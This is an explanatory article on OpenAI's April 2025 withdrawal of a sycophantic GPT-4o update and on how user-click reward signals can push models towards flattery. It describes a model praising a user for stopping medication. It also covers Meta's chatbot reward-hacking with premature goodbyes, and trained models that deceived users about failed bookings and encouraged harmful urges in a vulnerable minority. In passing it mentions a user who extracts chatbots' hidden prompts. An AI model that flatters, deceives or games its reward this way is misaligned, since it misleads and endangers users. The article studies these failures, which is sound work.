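# OpenAI's April 2025 sycophancy rollback and what its postmortem disclosed about reward signals

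## The update, its withdrawal and OpenAI's two explanations

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default language model in its chatbot, ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The updated model flattered users and agreed with them so much that many found it absurd and some found it dangerous. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days later. It published a short explanation on 29 April and a much longer one on 2 May. In the longer one it disclosed a change in the scores it had used to train the model, a subject AI companies seldom discuss in public. It had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and it believed that this, along with other changes, had weakened an existing score that kept flattery down.

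Researchers use the term sycophancy for a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users when it should correct or question them. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a study of how sycophantic models affect novices at problem-solving, gives a simple example of a model that accepts "18 - 12 = 5" because the user's prompt asserts it. The April model's behaviour went well beyond factual errors. In its long post of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI described the behaviour as "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions", and acknowledged that this could raise safety concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance.

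### How OpenAI updates a model

A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous quantity of writing. This makes it good at continuing a passage, which is not the same as answering a question well. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. OpenAI described two steps. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the company trains the model to imitate a broad set of ideal responses, some written by people and some by existing models. In the second, reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt and OpenAI rates them. The training process then adjusts the model's weights (the numbers inside it that determine its output) to make highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The model has no correct answer to copy at this stage, so what it learns depends on the ratings.

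A reward signal is any source of those ratings. OpenAI combines several and gives some more weight than others. It tries to capture, among other things, whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's published rules, and whether users like them. OpenAI wrote that the choice and weighting of signals shape how the finished model behaves, and admitted that each signal "has its quirks".

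A program can check the answer to a sum but not the tact of a response, and paying people to read every response in a training run would cost too much. Developers therefore train a second model, a reward model, to predict how a person would judge a response, and they use its prediction as the score. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, the post-training researcher Nathan Lambert (2025) explains that a textbook reward model predicts whether a response would fall among those that people chose or those they rejected. He infers that OpenAI built a less common kind, which predicts a user's click on a single response. In a later lecture, *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, Lambert calls the accuracy of a reward model "a proxy for a proxy", because the model is a learned guess at data that capture only part of what people want.

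A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the company places before the user's first message. Unlike post-training, it does not change the model's weights, so the company can rewrite it overnight without training anything. Users do not normally see it.

The April model broke a rule that OpenAI had already written down in its *Model Spec* (2025), a public document setting out the rules it wants its models to follow. The version in force during the episode was dated 11 April, two weeks before the update. OpenAI wrote there that it was training its models towards these principles and that the models in its products did "not yet fully reflect" them. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* (2025), a brief by four former US government technologists, quotes the *Model Spec*'s instruction "don't be sycophantic". Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT's 'annoying'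 new personality*, a report for Fortune, quotes its guidance that an assistant asked to critique someone's work should behave like "a firm sounding board" and not like "a sponge that doles out praise".

Before releasing a model, OpenAI tests it on fixed sets of prompts, has its own staff try it, and runs safety checks. If the model still looks like an improvement, the company runs an A/B test, giving it to a small number of users and comparing their behaviour with that of users on the old model. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which of two answers people prefer when shown both side by side, and how much they use the product.

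### From release to complaint

OpenAI added GPT-4o to ChatGPT in May 2024, and a year later it counted five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. Such an update often combines many small training changes that the company has tested separately. The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and more recent data.

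A New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), later described how the company had picked this version. Drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, it reported that engineers built many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different recipes, kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety, and tried those on some users in A/B tests. Users preferred the responses of one version, which employees came to call HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI released HH, although some of its expert testers had found the model's behaviour slightly off.

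The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe the update in a single paragraph dated 25 April. It lists better timing in saving memories, better problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes to the way it responds" that were meant to make the model more proactive. It doesn't mention reward signals. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on the social network X that the update had improved "both intelligence and personality". He soon conceded that the model "glazes too much" (internet slang for laying on praise) and promised a fix, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), a news report that the outlet began on 26 April and extended over the following days.

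Over the weekend users posted screenshots to complain. One had given ChatGPT a joke version of the trolley problem, a puzzle about whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. The user claimed to have sacrificed three cows and two cats to save a toaster. ChatGPT replied that the user had "prioritized what mattered most to you in the moment" and that the choice was revealing but not wrong (CNN, 2025). A Reddit user posted ChatGPT's response to a plan to sell literal "shit on a stick". The software developer and blogger Simon Willison quoted it in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*: "It's not just smart — it's genius." According to the Reddit post's title, ChatGPT also recommended putting $30,000 into the venture.

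In a third exchange, a user wrote that they had stopped taking their medication and had gone through a spiritual awakening, and the model replied, "I am so proud of you." Gerken reported in *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled* that OpenAI declined to comment on the case when the BBC asked.

People chose these screenshots because they were striking, and the toaster story is plainly invented. Even a large number of them could not establish how often ordinary conversations went the same way. OpenAI's admission in the long post that the update made the model "noticeably more sycophantic" is better evidence that the model had changed.

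### The changed system prompt and the rollback

OpenAI wrote that it watched early usage and feedback for two days, and that by Sunday 27 April the model was clearly not behaving as expected. Late that night the company updated the system prompt, the quickest change it could make.

OpenAI did not publish the old or the new system prompt. Willison asked online whether anyone had captured both, and @elder_plinius, a user who specialises in getting chatbots to reveal their hidden instructions, had. Willison published the differences in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (2025). The old prompt included an instruction to adapt to the user's tone and preferences over the course of a conversation, and the line "Try to match the user's vibe". The new one included instructions to engage "warmly yet honestly", be direct, and "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

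Aidan McLaughlin, who designs models at OpenAI, wrote on X that the company had launched with "a system message that had unintended behavior effects" and had found an antidote. Willison at first blamed the line about vibes. He later added a correction saying that OpenAI had confirmed the phrase did not cause the problem, that other observers reported it had been in the prompt for much longer, and that the new wording was a temporary measure while the company withdrew the model. Lambert also stressed that the update was a new set of model weights, not just a new prompt. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive whom The Decoder cited, explained that once training has made a model sycophantic, the behaviour is in the weights, and an instruction cannot simply switch it off. The Georgetown Law brief, published at the end of July, still lists McLaughlin's remark among the evidence on how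 the model became sycophantic, without the correction.

The real remedy was to restore an older model, which OpenAI began doing on Monday 28 April. The change took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the teams responsible for ChatGPT met that Monday in an improvised war room at the company's San Francisco headquarters to work out what had gone wrong. On Tuesday Altman announced that the rollback was complete for free users and that paying users would follow. Everyone was on the older model by late that day, according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo*. Accounts of how long the episode lasted range from three and a half to four days, depending on the start and end points used. A paying customer who got the update on Thursday 24 April and lost it late on Tuesday would have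 had it for about five days.

### Which version came back

In its two posts, OpenAI referred to the version it restored only as "an earlier version" and "the previous GPT‑4o version". Outside accounts disagree about which version it was. Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify it as one from late March 2025, which employees called GG. A newsletter article, *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, names a version dated 20 November 2024.

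The release notes support the Times's account. In them OpenAI recorded on 29 April that it had "reverted the most recent update to GPT-4o", and the update before that one is dated 27 March 2025. Returning to the November version would have meant also undoing the March update and another from January. According to the Times, OpenAI did not want to lose the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. The newsletter's date may come from the way OpenAI labels models for outside developers. In March it offered them the new version under the rolling name "chatgpt-4o-latest" and promised one with a fixed date later, so a writer looking for the last dated GPT-4o could easily have chosen the November version.

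The rollback gave users a less sycophantic model, but not one free of the fault. Altman had complained on X that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the model's personality "too sycophant-y and annoying". Counting back from late April, those updates include GG, the version OpenAI restored. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also conclude that GG was one of the versions Altman meant.

### What OpenAI gave as the cause

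OpenAI published a short post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April. It said it had meant to make the model's default personality more intuitive and effective, but had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. As a result, it said, the model's answers were "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI mentioned in passing that it uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to shape a model's behaviour, but did not indicate that the April update had changed how it used them.

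Three days later OpenAI offered a more specific account, which it called an early assessment. The changes concerning user feedback, memory and fresher data had each looked beneficial when tested alone, but together they may have made the model more sycophantic. OpenAI gave the example of the additional reward signal built from users' clicks. It believed that the changes together had weakened "our primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check", but did not explain what this primary signal was. It said that users' feedback can favour agreeable answers, so the new signal had probably amplified the shift. Memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. Hill and Valentino-DeVries gave a simpler and less hedged account in November 2025, reporting that the teams that examined HH found they had given too much weight to exchanges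 users liked.

Both posts are short on detail by the standards of a research paper, but they drew attention because companies so rarely tell the public which reward signals they use, or even that they have changed one. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in August 2024, its release note opened with "Bug fixes and performance improvements" and said the company wanted to describe exactly how the answers differed but was still researching how to do so. OpenAI was not unusual in this. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of companies that build large models, found them most opaque about their training data, their computing power and how people use their models after release. Willison had found the short post "relatively thin" and thought it more notable that OpenAI had published one at all. He was delighted with the long one, which he compared in *Expanding on what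 we missed with sycophancy* to a good outage postmortem, the report engineers write after a service fails. He was surprised that OpenAI had collected these clicks for a couple of years and had apparently only now used them to train the model in this way. Lambert, who has worked in the field, considered the testing procedures in the post standard practice and was most interested in its hints about training.

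## How users' clicks become a reward signal

OpenAI has not published how it turned thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks into a score. The closest published method is Meta's. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, May 2025) describes how Meta trained a chatbot to win more of the heart emojis that users can attach to its responses. OpenAI used thumbs instead of hearts, and it may have done any of the other steps differently.

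### From a tap to a score

Meta AI users can press and hold on a response and choose a heart. About 0.1% of the chatbot's messages get one. Meta logs the reaction along with the conversation that led up to it.

Meta AI also has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. To choose between the signals, Han and colleagues checked how well each one predicted whether a new user would still be active in the second week, controlling for first-day usage. A first-day heart ratio ten percentage points higher was associated with 8% higher odds of staying, compared with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down. Hearts also seemed clear in meaning and, at Meta's scale, plentiful enough to train on. These correlations don't establish that a chatbot that earned more hearts would keep more users, because someone who already likes a chatbot is more likely both to give hearts and to come back.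 Han and colleagues treat staying as a sign of long-term satisfaction, but Meta also has its own reasons to want users to stay.

Han and colleagues built a dataset of one million examples from the logs. Each example contains up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest message, the chatbot's response and a label, which is 1 if the user gave a heart and 0 if not. A random sample of that size would have contained only about a thousand hearts, so a model could have been right 99.9% of the time by always predicting no heart. They therefore added responses that had received hearts until such responses made up 10% of the data.

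Most of the zeros mean only that the user did not react. The user may have disliked the response, liked it and read on, or never thought of reacting. Thumbs ratings are more informative in this respect, since a thumbs-down is an explicit complaint. OpenAI has not said whether it trained only on rated responses or also counted unrated ones.

Han and colleagues next built the reward model from a small version of Llama 3, Meta's language model. They replaced the layer that produces words with one that produces a single number, *p*, the predicted probability of a heart. The penalty for each example is −log *p* if the user gave a heart and −log(1 − *p*) if not. If the model predicts 2%, for example, the penalty is 0.02 when no heart came and 3.9 when one did. Training adjusts the model to keep the total penalty low, so the model learns whatever in a conversation tends to go with hearts, and a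 heart for a kind word counts the same as a heart for a correct answer.

Because hearts are a hundred times more common in the training data than in real use, the predictions are too high. They averaged 2.2% for a chatbot that had no training on hearts. The overestimate does little harm, since the score only has to rank different responses to the same prompt.

Standard reward models learn from pairs of responses to the same prompt, so whatever made a person prefer one must be in the responses. Each click rates a single response from a different conversation, which makes it hard to separate the user's opinion of the response from their mood. To test how much this matters, Han and colleagues took a public set of paired judgements from the AI company Anthropic, removed one response from each pair at random, and trained a reward model on the rest as if it were click data. It was only 3% less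 accurate at ranking responses than a model trained on the pairs. This suggests that little accuracy is lost by using single responses, but the labels still came from people Anthropic had asked to compare two responses carefully, and real clicks are noisier.

The finished reward model predicted hearts well, scoring a response that had received a heart above one that had not about 85% of the time. It was poor at telling factual responses from false ones, and Han and colleagues concluded that it was likely to be useful only for improving tone or style.

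Han and colleagues then combined its score with those of two other reward models. One predicted which responses Meta's annotators would find more helpful, and the other penalised unsafe responses. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3. They trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight on hearts (0, 0.1 or 0.3).

Each objective also had its own prompts. The safety score applied to prompts written to provoke harmful answers, the helpfulness score to instructions and reasoning tasks, and the heart score to messages taken from real use. All three scores affected the same chatbot, but the heart score was the only one applied to the messages from real use. OpenAI wrote only that it rates a response "according to the reward signals", which could mean that several scores apply to every response.

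During training, the chatbot wrote four responses to each prompt, the reward model picked the best, and the chatbot was adjusted to make similar responses more likely. A penalty kept it from drifting too far from its starting point. Meta ran about 10,000 rounds of this, which took a day or two on 256 Nvidia H100 chips. No user clicks on anything during this process. The reward model's choices substitute for users' feedback, so the chatbot gets better at producing the responses the reward model rates highly.

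### Meta's live test

Meta then assigned users at random to one of the three versions and collected at least a million prompts for each.

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Average helpfulness score | Safety violations | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

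The helpfulness scores come from Meta's helpfulness reward model, and the safety figures are shares of responses to a set of safety test prompts.

The gains in hearts are relative to a very low rate. Hearts rose from about 1,000 per million responses to about 1,097 with the smaller weight and 1,280 with the larger. The smaller gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to nearly 19%. Even that interval is too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent although one person may have sent many. The larger gain is very unlikely to be due to chance.

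Heart reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship. Han and colleagues found that the responses became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, but their length hardly changed.

Helpfulness fell by about 4% in the version with the smaller weight and by 16% in the other, and the rate of safety violations rose by more than a percentage point in both. In their introduction, Han and colleagues report up to 28% more hearts "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but the version that gained 28% is the one whose helpfulness score fell by 16%. They preferred the version with a weight of 0.1, which they considered a healthy balance.

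The chatbot also began saying goodbye before users had finished the conversation. People tend to give a heart when a conversation ends well, so messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as the average message to have one. The reward model learned this association and passed it on to the chatbot. Even the version with the smaller weight answered one greeting by saying hello, adding that it had been nice chatting, and wishing the user a wonderful day. The version with the larger weight repeatedly said goodbye to someone who was typing gibberish. Both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means that a model raises its score in a way the score's designers did not want.

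Meta could catch this hack by counting a word, but agreement with a mistaken user is much harder to count, and Han and colleagues measured tone, helpfulness and safety but not sycophancy. Their test is good evidence that a click signal with a modest weight can change a chatbot's manner in ways nobody intended. It doesn't show how much more readily the chatbot would have endorsed a bad business plan. Han and colleagues also point out that users, not researchers, define what a click signal rewards, which makes it hard to know what to look for.

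### What is peculiar about clicks

Companies have long trained models on human judgements, usually from paid annotators who follow written guidelines. Users' clicks differ from annotators' judgements in several ways that are relevant to flattery.

Hearts are rare. When one message in a thousand gets one, a small group of enthusiastic users can supply a large share of the data. Typed feedback is also scarce, but it is mostly negative. *WildReward* (2026), a project to build reward models from ordinary chat logs, examined 10,000 follow-up messages and found that about 82% contained no feedback and 17% were negative, which leaves about 1% for praise. A company that counts hearts is therefore learning from unusual events, and it would get a rather different picture of the same users if it counted complaints.

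Users also choose whether and when to react. Hearts on Meta AI cluster in conversations about bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025), a study of typed feedback in two large sets of chat logs, found that the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random prompts. Some of the praise came from people who had talked a chatbot into breaking its rules and wanted it to continue. Meta's reward model similarly gave low scores to proper refusals, because users seldom give them a heart. Filtering the data barely helped, so Han and colleagues left it largely as it was and relied on the safety score to compensate. Refusals don't explain most complaints, however. Liu and colleagues found that they made up less than 3% of responses and were about equally common whether or not the user went on to complain.

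Users also click early, often before they can know whether the advice was any good. The best evidence on this comes from real users' ratings. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), by a team at Anthropic and two other institutions, used an AI classifier to examine more than 500,000 interactions that users of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, had rated. The classifier looked for conversations that risked leaving people with false beliefs, or with judgements or actions that did not reflect their own values. These conversations received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

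When conversations showed signs that harm had actually happened, ratings differed by the type of harm. Users who appeared to have adopted a false belief still gave more thumbs-up than average. Users who had acted on Claude's words in ways that didn't reflect their values, such as by sending a message it had drafted, gave far fewer thumbs-up than average, and many expressed regret. People mark down harm they have noticed, but someone who has come to believe something false has no reason to complain. Sharma and colleagues could not tell how the same users would have rated a more careful answer, and each rating applied to a whole conversation, so the comparison does not prove that users prefer the harmful version.

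Finally, users who click are judging responses to their own prompts, while an annotator who reads about a stranger's quarrel with a sister has no stake in who was right. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues published in October 2026, allows a rough comparison of the two groups. One of its datasets comes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people put their own questions to two models and vote for the better response. Another, Community Alignment, comes from annotators in five countries. For each dataset, the researchers calculated how often the preferred response was more validating than its rival, minus how often it was less validating. Where a user had made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter, the margin was 23.4 percentage points in favour of validation on Chatbot Arena and 2.3 points against it among the annotators.

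On Chatbot Arena, the general preference for agreeable responses also grew with the stakes of the user's claim, from 7.8 points when they were low to 16.3 when they were high. In a third dataset, in which crowdworkers played users, the preference shrank from 12.5 points to 2.9 as the stakes rose. These results fit the idea that people like to hear they are right about their own affairs. But the datasets also differ in their questions, models and instructions to voters, and across all topics the crowdworkers favoured agreement slightly more than the Arena's voters did. Bhattacharjee and colleagues stress that the overall preference for validation is weak and often appears where the user deserves agreement. Voting between two responses is also more deliberate than tapping a rating on one.

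### Experiments with simulated users

Researchers had warned about training models on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings before OpenAI's April update. In November 2024, Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested an extreme form of this training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Experimenting on real people would have been costly and ethically doubtful, so they had one language model play the users and trained another to please them.

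The researchers started with a small version of Llama 3 that had already had safety training and behaved well in nearly every case. The model held short conversations with a simulated user, starting from 128,000 different situations, and the user rated each conversation favourably or unfavourably. The researchers retrained the model on the conversations rated most and least favourably, and repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped rising. Their training method was designed for single ratings, such as a thumbs up or down, and does not need pairs of responses.

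There were four kinds of conversation. In the first, users talked to the chatbot as if to a therapist about a harmful urge, such as going back to drugs, and rewarded it for supporting them. Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging violence, theft and drug use. In the second, users wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and they could not see the error. The model learned to claim falsely that the booking had gone through, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In the third, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and the model played down the risks. In the fourth, it agreed with political views, however extreme.

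At first, every simulated user rewarded bad answers in this way, which is unrealistic for the therapy conversations. Williams and colleagues therefore reran those conversations with a mixed population. Most users rewarded sound advice, but a minority, whose background descriptions made them gullible or dependent on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement of their harmful urges. Even when the minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them and encourage those urges, while still giving everyone else sound advice. It did so even when the descriptions did not call these users gullible. Williams and colleagues pointed to ChatGPT's memory feature as one way a real chatbot could come to treat users with a particular profile differently.

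Neither of the obvious remedies fully worked. Mixing in standard safety data did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up three-quarters of the training material. Using another language model to veto harmful conversations before training worked better, but in the booking conversations the trained model stopped lying and instead talked users out of their trips. The trained models often scored no worse than the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

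Experiments with simulated users can show what this kind of training does if some people reward harmful answers and the model can tell who they are, but not how many such people there are, because Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions that made the simulated users behave that way. User feedback was also the main training objective in their experiments, whereas Meta gave hearts a weight of 0.1 or 0.3 alongside two other objectives. Meta found far milder effects with real people, a bubbly tone and unwanted farewells, though Han and colleagues don't report looking for small groups that the chatbot treated differently. Sharma and colleagues later provided part of the missing evidence about real users by studying their thumbs ratings, and found that they do give high ratings to some conversations that put them at risk.

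### The dispute over training on clicks

OpenAI's long post revived an argument about whether companies should train on such data at all. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, welcomed the disclosure but wrote that "including thumbs up data at all is risky", because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. Emmett Shear, who was OpenAI's interim chief executive for a few days in 2023, argued that the company's way of training on user feedback was misguided and would inevitably cause more trouble of this kind. He reasoned that a model that cheats on a maths problem produces a bad answer, while a model scored on users' reactions cheats by manipulating the users.

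OpenAI still called the new signal "often useful" and did not promise to drop it. Han and colleagues made a fuller case for using clicks, arguing that annotators follow guidelines written by researchers and may not care about the same things as the people who use a chatbot. They thought a company could keep the benefit and limit the damage by balancing the objectives, which in practice meant trying several weights and avoiding the one that produced the goodbyes. They admitted that preventing reward hacking altogether was an unsolved problem. They also suggested a stricter design that would count the heart score only for responses that already scored high on helpfulness.

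Balancing clicks against other scores works only if one of those scores counteracts whatever the clicks wrongly reward. Meta had such a score for safety violations, but it is less clear that companies have one for flattery and undue influence. Sharma and colleagues tested an Anthropic reward model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses, on 360 artificial prompts designed to invite the risky behaviour they had studied. They generated 32 responses to each prompt with Claude and used the reward model to select among them. This barely changed how common the behaviour was. A reward model that is neutral on the behaviour would do little to counteract it if a company added clicks that favoured it.

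At least one other team at Meta has since taken a different position. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., March 2026) describes how Meta developed the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained models to predict several user reactions, including thumbs-up and whether the user would continue the conversation, but judged them "unsuitable for direct optimization in online RL", meaning reinforcement learning in which the chatbot trains on its own fresh responses.

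The reasons match what Han and colleagues had seen. Users often skip the thumbs-up when a chatbot asks a clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so the score favours long answers over questions. They also click at the end of a conversation, when thanks and good wishes are common. Nie and colleagues say that this bias reproduces ChatGPT's sycophancy problem, although OpenAI's long post contains nothing about how conversations end. The score also varied with the type of conversation and the user's mood in earlier turns, which have little to do with the quality of the latest response.

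The team now uses these predictions only as an extra score when it ranks candidate responses, the best of which go into the next model's training data. This is only a partial retreat, because clicks still help decide what the model imitates. Han and colleagues had also trained their chatbot by picking the best of several responses. The difference is how strongly and directly the process favors responses predicted to earn clicks. Meta was also still trying to please users. Its main reward signal came from trained annotators who ranked responses by how engaging they were, and the project aimed to make people chat more.

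Leaving users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks out of training would not eliminate sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three models whose developers had released a copy from every stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning but before any training on human preferences, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The study didn't test click data, so it doesn't show whether clicks make sycophancy worse.

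The evidence supports Lowe's caution about training a model directly to win approval. It is much weaker against using clicks to find out what went wrong. OpenAI's one stated reason for valuing the signal was that "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong", which is a reason to learn from complaints, whereas Lowe objected to the thumbs-up. Learning from complaints gave mixed results when Liu and colleagues trained a model on answers that a stronger model had rewritten to address them. The model did better on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones. A company could still use the thumbs-down and leave out the thumbs-up, but OpenAI has not said how much each contributed to the signal it added in April.

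## How an added signal can weaken the check on flattery

OpenAI blamed the April changes together, rather than the new click signal alone, writing that they "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal". If so, a check on flattery failed even though nobody had removed it. OpenAI published no experiment to back this up, but the claim is arithmetically possible, and later research supports parts of it.

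### A worked example

In an invented example, a user says something false, and the model can either agree or correct them. The primary signal gives the agreeing answer 0.4 and the correcting answer 0.7. The click signal, which predicts a thumbs-up, gives them 0.9 and 0.4. If the click signal makes up a share *w* of the total score, the agreeing answer gets 0.4 + 0.5*w* and the correcting answer gets 0.7 − 0.3*w*. The two scores are equal at *w* = 0.375, and the agreeing answer scores higher when *w* is above that.

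This can happen even if the company doesn't reduce the primary signal's weight. If that weight stays at 1 and the company adds clicks on top, the agreeing answer gets the higher total score once clicks have a weight above 0.6. That is the same ratio as 0.375 for clicks to 0.625 for the primary signal. The primary signal's scores are the same as before, but they no longer determine which answer wins.

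The standard training method then rewards the model for high scores and penalises it for drifting from its starting point. In theory, the best compromise multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(β*r*), where *r* is the answer's score, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A smaller penalty for drifting means a larger β, which pushes the model harder towards high scores. Suppose the model agrees 30% of the time before this training and β is 10.

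| Share on clicks (*w*) | Score for agreeing | Score for correcting | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 2% |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 10% |
| 0.375 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 30% |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 34% |
| 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 72% |

At *w* = 0.2, for instance, the agreeing answer scores 0.14 lower. Multiplying by β gives 1.4, and exp(−1.4) is about 0.25, so training cuts the odds of agreement to about a quarter, from 30:70 to about 7:70.

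Now suppose the company makes two changes, each moving 0.2 of the total weight to signals that favour agreement as clicks do. Either change alone leaves agreement at 10%, well below the 30% the model started with, but together they raise it to 34%. The second change adds about three times as much agreement as the first, although it is the same size. This fits OpenAI's statement that each change "had looked beneficial individually". However, anyone who measured agreement would have seen either change alone raise it from 2% to 10%.

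How hard the company trains the model also matters. At *w* = 0.4, the agreeing answer leads by only 0.02. With β at 10, that lead barely moves the model from its starting point, but with β at 100 it would raise agreement to 76%.

The example treats every change as a shift in reward weights, but two of the changes OpenAI named, to memory and to the freshness of the data, could have affected the result in other ways. If details about the user made the model start out agreeing, say, 50% of the time instead of 30%, agreement at *w* = 0.2 would end at 20% instead of 10%. Fresher data might have contained more conversations in which the primary signal scored agreement and correction about equally. OpenAI has not explained how either change would have weakened the primary signal.

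### When training amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the general conditions under which this kind of training makes a model more sycophantic. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback. They count an answer as sycophantic if it endorses a false belief that the user has stated or implied. Their central theorem is:

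change in agreement = Cov(agreement, exp(β*r*)) ÷ average of exp(β*r*)

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. Both terms on the right refer to the answers the model would have given before this training. Agreement therefore rises exactly when the agreeing answers among them tend to have higher values of exp(β*r*). The theorem holds for any source of scores, including clicks, and for any mixture of signals.

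If every answer either agrees with the false belief or corrects it, the change in the rate of agreement is proportional to the product of two factors. The first is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the starting rate of agreement, so training has little to amplify in a model that almost never agrees. The second is the average of exp(β*r*) for agreeing answers minus the average for correcting ones.

Shapira and colleagues define the mean reward gap as the average score of agreeing answers minus the average score of correcting answers. If the gap is positive, a little training makes the model more sycophantic.

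Heavy training can have the opposite effect from light training, because the exponential gives so much weight to the highest scores. If every agreeing answer scores 1, while nine in ten corrections score 0 and the tenth scores 5, corrections average only 0.5, so light training favours agreement. Heavier training favours the corrections that score 5, and agreement falls. The reverse can happen if a few agreeing answers score exceptionally high. A company therefore can't safely predict the result of a long training run from the average scores of its signals.

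Shapira and colleagues then traced the gap back to the people whose judgements train the reward model. They considered pairs in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them. The gap depends on the average log-odds that the agreeing answer wins. Even if agreeing answers win most pairs, this average can be below zero when a few of them lose overwhelmingly. This part of the theory assumes that people compare two answers to the same prompt, so it applies only loosely to OpenAI's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which users give to one answer at a time.

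### Testing the reward models

To see how often real reward models favour agreement, the researchers took questions from general-knowledge tests and added pressure from a user. In some prompts, the user suggested an answer but said they were unsure. In others, the user challenged the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when instructed to support the user and 64 when instructed to be accurate. For example, when a user thought that muscle turns into fat without exercise, half the answers confirmed this and half explained why it was wrong.

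Public reward models gave a higher average score to the agreeing answers on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts and to the correcting answers on the rest. The share favouring agreement was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

These figures are rough. The instructions to support the user also changed the tone of the answers, and a reward model may score an answer higher just for its encouraging tone. Not every prompt contained a mistake; in one, the user asked the model for its favourite colour and suggested blue. The three reward models were also small, with at most about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that companies often use much larger ones.

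Newer reward models can do better. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports how often reward models that had favoured the right answer switched to favouring a wrong one when the user suggested it. DeBERTa, a small model of a type that Shapira and colleagues also tested, switched in 55 to 87% of cases, depending on the set of questions. Skywork-Qwen, an 8-billion-parameter model, switched in 20 to 37%. Even a fairly good reward model can therefore discourage sycophancy on most questions but encourage it on a sizeable minority.

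Shapira and colleagues then tested whether the gap predicts behaviour. They used best-of-N, in which a model writes N answers and a reward model picks the highest-scoring one. Increasing N has much the same effect as training harder. As N grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward model had favoured agreement, and less so on prompts where it had favoured correction. The result is more convincing because the researchers had measured the gap on answers from a different model.

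Best-of-N selects among a model's answers without changing the model. Shapira and colleagues offer only one comparison that involves training, in which a model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it. A direct test of OpenAI's claim would require mixing two competing signals and varying their weights, which they did not do. Meta's live experiment with hearts varied the weights but did not measure sycophancy.

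### Penalising agreement

The theory also suggests a remedy. During training, the company could subtract a penalty, λ, from the score of any answer that agrees with a user's false belief. Shapira and colleagues calculated the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement:

λ = (1/β) × ln(average exp(β*r*) for agreeing answers ÷ average exp(β*r*) for correcting answers)

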